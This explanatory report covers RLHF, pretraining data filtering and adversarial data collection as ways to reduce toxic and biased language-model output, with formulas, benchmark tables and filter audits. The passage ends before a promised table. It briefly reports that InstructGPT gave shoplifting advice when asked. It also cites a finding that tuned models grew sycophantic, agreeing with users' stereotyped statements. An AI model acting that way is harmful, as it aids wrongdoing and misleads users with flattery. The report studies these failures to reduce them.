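# Adversarial data collection and pretraining data filtering as complements to RLHF for reducing toxic and biased model outputs

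## What RLHF does about toxic and biased text, and what it leaves undone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of its responses are better. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. They have also hoped it would stop the model from insulting people or repeating stereotypes about them, which it learns to do from its initial training text, largely taken from the web. RLHF reduces insults in some settings but does little about stereotypes, so researchers have looked for methods to complement it. One is adversarial data collection, in which people or other models try to make a system produce harmful output, and developers then train on the results. Another is pretraining data filtering, in which developers remove harmful text from the corpus before training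 begins.

The suggestion to combine RLHF with adversarial data collection and pretraining data filtering dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF. To understand why Ouyang, Wu and colleagues thought RLHF needed help, and how each addition could help, one has to know what RLHF optimises.

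### From web text to a tuned model

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text corpus. This objective does not distinguish polite text from abusive text, so whatever is likely in the corpus becomes likely in the output. A base model also does not reliably answer questions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder.

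Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the responses. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

Preference tuning is any later training that uses judgements of which response is better. RLHF does it in two steps. First the contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The loss is

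$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as preferred responses score further above rejected ones. Behind it stands an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, on which the difference between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A gap of 2.94 means that people pick the higher-scoring response 95% of the time. Only gaps matter, and the reward model can learn a gap only from comparisons that somebody has made.

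In the second step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model towards higher scores. InstructGPT's full objective has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

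Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first part is the reward. The second is a penalty for diverging from the supervised model; averaged over the responses of the model in training, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. The third part, the pretraining mix, continues to train the model on next-token prediction with text from GPT-3's original corpus.

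Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining examples into reinforcement learning because PPO alone had lowered GPT-3's results on public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising the KL penalty a hundredfold, from their usual $\beta = 0.02$ to 2.0, did not fix this. Adding the pretraining examples, with $\gamma = 27.8$ and eight examples for every reinforcement learning episode, reversed most of the decline. RLHF, as OpenAI practised it, therefore continued to train the model on raw web text while also training it to produce responses people preferred.

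OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, reports that tuning them took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and concludes that tuning mostly brings out abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, the contents of the pretraining corpus should still matter after tuning.

Many developers have since dropped the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above without the pretraining mix and used the fact that its best possible solution has a known form:

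$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the supervised model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

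$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only a fixed set of comparisons, without a scoring network or sampling from the model during training. The comparisons need not come from people. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) includes a DPO run with $\beta = 0.1$ in which a toxicity classifier labelled the pairs.

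### Measuring toxicity and bias

Toxic text is rude, insulting, hateful or threatening. In practice, text usually counts as toxic if an automatic classifier scores it that way. The standard classifier has been Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google unit, and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team developed to improve online discussions. It scores each text from 0 (nontoxic) to 1 (toxic). Because it scores texts one at a time, it cannot detect a pattern that appears only across many texts. It may well also miss contempt expressed politely, since it was built for comment threads.

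Perspective API will stop running after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score a new model on the scale that the InstructGPT results use. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson about the infrastructure that research measurements depend on.

A comparison between methods can hold up when the toxicity classifier changes. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) generated continuations of 500 prompts from several RLHF-trained models and scored them with four classifiers. The methods that had beaten standard PPO by a wide margin did so under all four, but the size of the margin varied. One method cut toxicity about fourfold according to the main classifier and about tenfold according to two others. Those two were trained on the same collection of labelled comments, so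 their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Large differences between methods probably hold across classifiers, but small ones may not.

The usual test material is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentence openings for the model to continue. A typical one reads "The hazing got the team suspended for an entire year, so". The score depends heavily on which openings the tester picks. Ouyang and colleagues drew 5,000 spread evenly from harmless to very toxic, and they warn that this inflates the absolute numbers. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used about 1,200 openings known to draw toxic continuations and a similar number of harmless ones. They generated five continuations for each opening, took the highest toxicity score of the five, and averaged these scores across openings. This measure, which they call expected maximum toxicity, will exceed a plain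 average for the same model. Neither version tests a conversation, and a low score does not mean that the model wrote anything sensible, since very short or broken continuations are seldom toxic.

Hartvigsen and colleagues published ToxiGen in 2022 to address implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without open abuse. Because it focuses on hostility to groups, it does not cover ordinary abuse of one person.

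Social bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model describes or treats social groups, is harder to detect because one response seldom reveals it. A model that makes every mechanic male is biased, even though each story about a male mechanic is unobjectionable by itself. Winogender tests for this with sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". CrowS-Pairs uses similar pairs for a wider range of groups, for instance changing the name Carl to Jerome in a sentence about a hard worker. Ouyang and colleagues used 120 items from Winogender and 1,508 from CrowS-Pairs. For each pair, they computed how likely the model was to produce each sentence and expressed the balance as entropy in bits. A model with no preference scores 1, and one that favors one sentence 80 to 20 scores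 0.72.

Entropy measures how strong a preference is but not its direction. A model that firmly favoured anti-stereotypes would look as biased as one that firmly favoured stereotypes, and a model that had simply become more certain about everything would look more biased than before. Averages that include direction can also mislead, because opposite biases can cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested the reward models themselves and found overall bias scores near zero that came from this cancellation. Results also varied by dataset. Of the five reward models they studied closely, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

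BBQ, published by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, tests for bias with question answering. A model does badly if it settles an ambiguous question in favour of the dominant group, or gives different answers to questions that differ only in the group mentioned. This is closer to how people use a chatbot than comparing sentence probabilities. But a model could answer these questions perfectly and still write stories in which the mechanics are mostly men.

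### What InstructGPT's tests found

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022 and has replaced it many times since, but its results still matter because they define the problem this report addresses. Ouyang and colleagues ran each test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The figures below are for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

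| Test | Instruction | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, mean toxicity (lower is better) | none | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| | respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| | offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Winogender, entropy (higher means less preference) | none | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| | respectful | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, entropy (higher means less preference) | none | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |
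| | respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.243 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only with the respectful instruction. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 25% fewer toxic outputs in that case; the mean toxicity score was about 16% lower. The improvement disappeared with no instruction. With the offensive instruction, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, and the gap was larger for the 6-billion-parameter version, which scored 0.512 against 0.261 for the GPT-3 model of the same size. Human raters judged continuations of 1,729 prompts with and without the respectful instruction, and they agreed with the classifier that InstructGPT was less toxic with it and about as toxic as GPT-3 without it. On prompts from its own customers, OpenAI found no significant improvement. Outputs that contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class or encouraged abuse were about equally rare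 from both models.

RLHF trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, including harmful ones, because contractors were asked to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training comparisons. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A reward model fitted to such comparisons can score a vile response highly if the user wanted one. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 rambled, while InstructGPT gave advice on which shelves to target and how to switch bar codes.

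Human raters found the supervised model the least toxic of all the models, but they also found its continuations the least plausible and liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it was writing very short or degenerate text, so its low toxicity is not necessarily a reason to stop at supervised training.

InstructGPT showed no improvement on bias. Without an instruction, its entropies are nearly identical to GPT-3's. With the respectful instruction they are lower, which means more bias on this measure. Ouyang and colleagues interpreted that result cautiously because the models seemed to become more certain of their choices whether or not the choices were stereotypical. The pretraining mix may partly explain why the figures without an instruction are so close. PPO without the mix scored 0.618 on Winogender, and adding the mix brought the score back up to 0.737, as one would expect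 from extra training on the text that had shaped GPT-3's sentence probabilities.

Li and colleagues (2024) extended the evidence beyond one company's models and one set of contractors. They trained four open models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences, once with PPO and once with DPO. The net change in toxicity was negligible, because supervised fine-tuning raised it slightly and preference tuning brought it down again. They attribute this to the training data, in which 5.7% of the preferred responses scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model some toxicity because it copies the preferred responses, and preference tuning then teaches it to avoid some because the rejected responses are toxic more often.

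Bias increased during training. Li and colleagues presented the models with stereotyped statements and asked whether they agreed, and the rate of agreement rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to agree with users in general. If so, the result is partly a measure of flattery, and it also differs from the sentence preferences that Winogender records. Still, neither study gives any reason to expect that training on general-purpose human preferences will reduce bias as a by-product.

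### The 2022 proposal and the odds of an insult

Ouyang and colleagues closed by suggesting several things to try. One was an adversarial set-up in which "labelers find the worst-case behaviors of the model", label them and add them to the training data. They cited a 2019 study by Dinan and colleagues in which crowdworkers attacked a dialogue safety system. They also suggested combining RLHF with filtering the pretraining data, and cited conditional-likelihood filtering, a 2021 method from Ngo and colleagues.

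The InstructGPT paper suggests filtering either the corpus used to train the base model or only the pretraining data mixed back in during RLHF. Filtering only the mix takes far less compute because the base model doesn't have to be retrained. It also addresses the paper's concern that the mix might make undesirable behaviour more likely if the pretraining data contains it. InstructGPT's toxicity scores give that concern little support. With no instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 0.228 without the mix and 0.234 with it, but when instructed to be respectful, it scored lower with the mix.

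The two suggestions look like items on a wish list, but the mathematics of preference tuning gives each a separate job. Take the formula for the best solution of the KL-regularised objective, without the pretraining mix, and apply it to two possible responses to the same prompt, an insult and a polite reply. Dividing one by the other removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{insult})}{\pi^*(\text{polite})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{insult})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{polite})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(\text{insult}) - r(\text{polite})}{\beta}\right)$$

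The odds after tuning are the odds before tuning times a factor that depends only on the reward difference and $\beta$.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a polite reply and an insult are the only possible responses, that raters prefer the polite reply 95% of the time, and that $\beta = 1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is $\log(95/5) = \log 19$, so tuning divides the odds of an insult by 19. A model that insulted people 40% of the time before tuning would do so 3.4% of the time afterward, and one that started at 10% would end at 0.6%.

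Now suppose the reward model never learned a difference on this kind of prompt, because raters never compared responses to anything like it. The exponential is then 1, so tuning leaves the two models' insult rates at 40% and 10%.

Filtering targets the first factor, the base rate. Its main attraction is that it helps even where the reward model does not, so a developer need not have foreseen the prompt. Adversarial data targets the second factor, the reward difference, by supplying comparisons on prompts where that difference was missing or favoured the wrong output. It does nothing for a prompt that the attackers didn't cover and the reward model doesn't generalise to. In the illustration, the gains multiply. Cutting the base rate from 40% to 10% divides the odds by 6 and a learned preference divides them by 19, so together they divide the odds by 114.

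Some of InstructGPT's results fit this picture. With no instruction, its toxicity barely differed from GPT-3's. The same was true of PPO without the pretraining mix, so the mix cannot fully explain the result. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are sentence fragments, quite unlike the customer requests the reward model learned from. A reward difference close to zero on such prompts would leave the base rate of toxicity unchanged, as seems to have happened. When the instruction asked for offensive text, the reward difference seems to have had the wrong sign, favoring toxic outputs.

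For social bias, the reward often gives a weak signal or pushes in the wrong direction. A rater comparing a story about a male mechanic with one about a female mechanic has no particular reason to prefer either, and a single comparison can't reveal a habit that shows only across a thousand stories. Where reward models do score one kind of text higher, they can make the bias worse. The leading reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested scored anti-stereotypes above stereotypes for race and religion, but did the reverse for gender and profession. Fully optimising a model against such a reward would move it towards gender stereotypes.

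The illustration overstates the effect of preference tuning in that real training stops short of the optimum, but understates it in that $\beta = 1$ is a far heavier penalty than the 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used. At 0.02, a 51-to-49 preference for the polite reply would in theory divide the odds of an insult by about 7, and a 95-to-5 preference would nearly eliminate insults. InstructGPT still produced toxic text at that setting, which suggests that its reward model had learned preferences with gaps and errors, or that training never got near the optimum. The base rate in the formula is also that of the supervised model, whereas a filter changes the base model, one training step earlier. The demonstrations used in supervised training can remove part of the filter's effect or put some toxicity back, as Li and colleagues found.

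The two factors may not be separate. The formula assumes that a developer can change one while holding the other fixed, and only experiments can test that assumption. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model from a GPT-3 model, so its ability to recognise insults came largely from the unfiltered corpus. A reward model built from a model pretrained on filtered text might be worse at telling an insult from a polite reply, which would shrink the reward difference along with the base rate.

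## How toxic text is found and removed from a training corpus

A pretraining filter's effectiveness depends on how accurately it identifies text to remove, and no team can check this by reading the whole corpus. C4, a corpus made from one 2019 snapshot of the web, holds about 365 million documents even after cleaning. Developers therefore use a program to score each document and remove those that score beyond a chosen cut-off.

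A filter can drop harmless text or keep harmful text. Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of dropped documents that were harmful, and recall is the share of all harmful documents that the filter dropped. A stricter cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts the methods they describe into eight types. Some developers filter with word lists, toxicity classifiers or lists of banned web addresses. Others choose trusted sources, score documents for quality, or involve people in choosing the data. Many recent reports give little more than a sentence about a safety policy, and some, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter. Most of what outsiders know about filter errors therefore comes from open corpora.

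### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter flags any document that contains a word on a list. C4 excludes every page with a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. The method takes little compute, and anyone can see why a page was removed. But it ignores context and misses contempt expressed in ordinary words.

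Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist to see what it had removed. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, removing 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the rest. A long document is more likely to contain a listed word, so the blocklist removes a larger share of long texts, whatever their subject.

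In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of these pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the removals in that small sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to make, but the others included pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

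The audit's best-known result is that the blocklist removed some dialects of English far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to a dialect using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to 60 million geolocated tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents counted as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

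These figures are based on the pages' wording because their authors are unknown, and a model fitted to tweets may classify web pages poorly. Some words on the blocklist, including a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, could also cause the dialect model to put a page in the African American category, in which case the model and the blocklist would be detecting the same words. That overlap is unlikely to explain all of the sevenfold gap, but 42% is not an estimate of how much of Black authors' writing C4 lost.

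Different word lists also remove different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied C4's list and one derived from Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech, to web sentences that name a person. C4's list most often matched sexual words. The most common matches for the Hatebase list included "slave" and "dykes", but also phrases with no hostile meaning, such as "married to" and "of white". C4's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Part of that gap comes from pornography, since pornographic actor was the occupation most often removed among Western women. Even when such removals are intended, they reduce the proportion of women in the corpus.

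### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each text a score, so it can in principle tell a medical use of a word from an abusive one. The developer then chooses the score above which text is removed. Dolma, an open corpus, came with a small classifier trained on the Jigsaw collection of labelled comments. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual language model, used a separate classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This quota removes the same share however toxic a language's web pages are. A fixed threshold removes more from a more toxic corpus, but it relies on scores meaning the same thing in every language.

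Toxicity classifiers differ widely in what they flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them on the same sentences. Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.8, flagged 459, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged nearly everything that Perspective did, but only 36% of what Dolma's classifier did. Developers who report removing toxic text with a classifier therefore tell readers little about what they removed unless they also name the classifier and the threshold.

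Long documents are also hard to score. Most toxicity classifiers were trained on comments, so a developer who wants to score a web page has to split it into pieces and combine their scores. If the page takes the score of its worst piece, one quoted insult can get a long article removed. If the developer averages the scores, a page with a paragraph of abuse can pass because the rest is harmless. Removing individual tokens avoids this choice and could keep harmless text that would otherwise be lost. As an indication of how much, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that only half the tokens were medical in documents that a classifier had marked as medical.

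### Excluding whole sources

A developer can also judge a page by where it comes from. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that saves a great deal of computing by rejecting pages before their text is extracted. It drops pages from 4.6 million listed domains and scores every remaining web address by the words in it, weighted by severity.

Blocklists used to filter a corpus were often made for some other purpose. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, used a blocklist made up of about 3.7 million adult addresses, which schools use to control internet access. The list covers some social networks because their users can post adult material. That is sensible for a school, but a corpus may lose a whole site's conversations because of a fraction of its posts. *Building a Large Japanese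 Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list of hosts made for its own corpus by measuring how many of each site's pages contained forbidden expressions. The method deliberately favoured recall, and the paper acknowledges that many harmless sites ended up on the list.

Excluding authors would work the same way, and might be possible on a forum with user accounts. It is seldom an option for general web text, because a crawl rarely records who wrote a page.

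Text from good sources still has to be checked for toxicity. GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to keep web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Such a filter can keep hateful pages that are well written and discard harmless ones that are badly written. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two filters modelled on this approach. The one trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, which raised the flagged share of the corpus by about a quarter. The filter trained on Wikipedia also kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than the rest.

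### Scoring documents with a language model

The filter that the InstructGPT paper recommended came from the company Cohere. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wanted to catch hateful pages that contain no listed word, without having to label a training set. Their method uses what a language model has already learned about which statements tend to follow which texts:

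1. Train a language model on the unfiltered corpus. Theirs had 1.5 billion parameters and 366 gigabytes of text, from C4 and Cohere's own web scrapes.
2. Write trigger phrases, which are short statements of the views to be removed. The four they used for the main filter concerned race, immigration and politics; one was "Antifa is anti-American."
3. Take an excerpt from the start of each document and append a trigger phrase, keeping the whole within 384 tokens.
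4. Compute the log-likelihood of the phrase given the excerpt, and repeat for each phrase.
5. Rank the documents by their highest score and drop those above a threshold.

For a document excerpt $d$ and a set of trigger phrases $T$, the score is

$$s(d) = \max_{t \in T}\; \log p(t \mid d)$$

and the filter drops the document if $s(d) > -4.0$. After a page of white supremacist propaganda, a racist statement is a fairly unsurprising next sentence. After a recipe it is very surprising, and the score is low. If −4.0 were the total for a whole phrase, the model would have to give that exact sentence a probability of nearly 2%, which is implausibly high, so the figure is presumably an average per token.

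The score measures how well a phrase fits a page. A phrase may fit because the page shares its view or only because the page discusses the same subject. An essay against racism can make a racist sentence likely, since the essay may quote one next. Ngo and colleagues list pages removed by the Antifa phrase, including a newspaper's rules for commenters, a remark about taking morals from religion, and a report on Donald Trump's complaints about German cars. These pages all scored between −3.6 and −4.0, close to the cut-off, where the worst mistakes are to be expected.

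Taking the maximum over several phrases also distorts the results. Some phrases are likelier than others after almost any text, and the formula does not correct for this, so a common phrase can cause more removals than a rarer, more toxic one. Phrases about politics found harmful text better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, which Ngo and colleagues suspect is because their corpus contained a lot of news. They also found that models with 128 million and 355 million parameters were too small to score text reliably, so the method needs much more compute than a word list.

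The researchers tested the filter by training 355-million-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. They always applied a blocklist before the likelihood filter. They measured toxicity as the maximum Perspective API score over continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, whereas InstructGPT used an average. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The One Billion Word benchmark measures perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a set of sentences.

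| Training data | Maximum toxicity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% | 41.3 |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.2% | 46.7 |
| Blocklist, then likelihood filter with all four phrases | 0.78 | 67.5% | 43.5 |
| Blocklist only, then 30,000 further steps on the likelihood-filtered corpus | 0.80 | 61.9% | 47.7 |

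The likelihood filter reduced toxicity twice as much as the blocklist had, although it removed only another 3.7% of the corpus. The improvement did not come simply from filtering with the same tool used to measure toxicity, because Perspective API was not used to choose what to remove, and most of the removed text would have passed a Perspective filter. Continuing to train an existing model on the filtered corpus worked nearly as well as training a new one from scratch, which is useful for developers who can't afford a second pretraining run.

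The language-modelling results are harder to believe. The blocklist lowered the LAMBADA score by almost six points, and removing yet more text from the same corpus apparently recovered five of them. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the likelihood filter leaves a better corpus. They may be right, but a 3.7% cut is small for such a large recovery, and variation between training runs could be part of the explanation. The toxicity results also call for caution. Filters that used a single phrase produced toxicity scores from 0.75 to 0.84, and the best of them beat the filter that combined all four phrases. Differences of a few hundredths are probably noise. The fall from 0.93 to around 0.8 is better supported because it appeared in most of the filtered models.

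### How much harmful text the filter catches

Eleven people at Cohere labelled a sample of documents that the filter had marked to remove or keep. They counted a document as harmful if it contained identity-based hate speech, propaganda or misinformation. Expository documents discuss such material without promoting it, and counterspeech argues against it.

| Filter's proposal | Harmful | Expository or counterspeech | Harmless | Unreadable or not English |
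|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 9.43% | 5.86% | 83.16% | 1.55% |
| Keep | 0.66% | 0.80% | 92.66% | 5.88% |

The precision is 9.43%, meaning that about one in eleven removed documents was harmful. The score is still informative, since a document marked for removal was 14 times as likely to be harmful as one marked to keep.

Recall depends on how much the filter removes, which the paper doesn't make clear. Ngo and colleagues describe the high-scoring documents as the top 10% by likelihood, but their threshold of −4.0 removed 3.7% of the corpus, and the labels could apply to either set of documents. Applying the same percentages to 100,000 documents gives the following.

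| Per 100,000 documents | If the filter removes 3.7% | If the filter removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 349 | 943 |
| Harmful documents kept | 636 | 594 |
| Recall | 35% | 61% |
| Expository or counterspeech documents removed | 217 | 586 |
| Share of all such documents removed | 22% | 45% |
| Harmless documents removed | 3,077 | 8,316 |

On the first reading, the filter misses almost two-thirds of the harmful documents. On the second, it catches most of them but also removes nearly half the text that explains or opposes hatred. Either way, 0.66% of the remaining documents are harmful, which would be more than two million documents in a corpus the size of C4.

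Low precision does less damage in pretraining than it would in deciding whom to ban from a forum, because web text is plentiful and losing 3% of the harmless pages at random would hardly matter. But the harmless pages that a filter removes are the ones that share vocabulary with hateful text, and they include much of the text that could teach a model why a slur is offensive or what racism has done.

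### Error rates in recent audits

Classifiers built since then appear far more accurate in published tests. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting harm. Two experts at Microsoft labelled 491 web pages, and the researchers compared several tools on them. Perspective API had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half the toxic pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a detailed prompt, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79.

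Running GPT-4o on a whole corpus would be very expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters. HarmFormer scored 0.88 for precision and 0.81 for recall on test pages labelled by the same GPT-4o prompt, which mostly shows that it had learned to copy the prompt. On a separate set of short texts published by OpenAI, its precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.84. It was weakest on hate and violence, the content that matters most for this subject, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 on sexual content. Many of the errors were news reports that quoted hateful statements. The likelihood filter also confused what a text is about with the stance it takes.

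Precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision on the web, because toxic pages are much rarer there. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a third of the pages are toxic, as in the Microsoft test set, 89% of the pages it flags will be toxic. If 2% are toxic, only 25% will be. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are many more harmless pages for it to flag by mistake.

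An audit of real pretraining text suggests the drop can be even steeper. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) scored about 500 million documents from the open corpus Dolma 3 with SafeLM, a classifier that rates harm from 0 to 5. Documents rated 3 or more made up 5.5% of the tokens. An audit of 975 documents that SafeLM had predicted to be severe confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. The audit did not measure how many harmful documents SafeLM missed, so it gives no estimate of recall.

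Mendu and colleagues applied their GPT-4o prompt to a million pages each from C4 and Common Crawl, the web archive from which C4 was made. Toxic sexual content made up 2.2% of the Common Crawl pages and 0.5% of the C4 pages, while hate and violence made up 0.2% and 0.3%, respectively. These figures are consistent with the blocklist having removed much of the pornography but little of the hateful text. The comparison is rough, because the samples may come from different years and C4's other cleaning steps also changed the mix of pages.

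Human reviewers often reject filters' decisions. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin: the two word lists from the 2025 survey, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure overstates the ordinary error rate because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students were also asked whether removing a sentence would do more harm than keeping it, which sets a higher bar for removal than toxicity alone.

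Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, C4's word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Both figures are high because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they show which filter was responsible rather than how much of the web it would remove. The Hatebase list contains few words about transgender people, so it flagged slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning them (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). Swapping one list for the other would change which group lost more text.

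Some of the disagreement can't be resolved by better technology. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and where 1 is perfect. Stranisci and colleagues found that some advertisements for sex workers were marked for removal because they treated women as commodities, while similar ones were marked to keep because removing them would make sex workers invisible. A more accurate classifier could apply either judgement, but someone would first have to choose which one.

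## What a filtered corpus does to the model trained on it

Filtering a corpus reduces both the abusive text and the text about abuse that a model is trained on. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by pretraining 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. One was C4, without the word blocklist used to filter its published version. The other was the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including books, code, medical papers and web pages.

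### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

Longpre and colleagues scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, using five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They then tested each model's generated text, its ability to recognise toxic text, and its factual knowledge.

To measure toxic generation, or how often a model writes abuse, the researchers tested each base model without further training. They had it continue every RealToxicityPrompts opening 25 times and counted the openings that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more for toxicity. They also added a set of prompts about gender, race and religion.

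Toxicity identification is how well a model recognises abuse in other people's text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from ToxiGen, from a collection of offensive stereotypes called Social Bias Frames, and from two rounds of DynaHate, a set of texts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. The score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one.

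The remaining tests were question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity. The table gives the results for C4 as average percentage changes from the model trained on the whole corpus.

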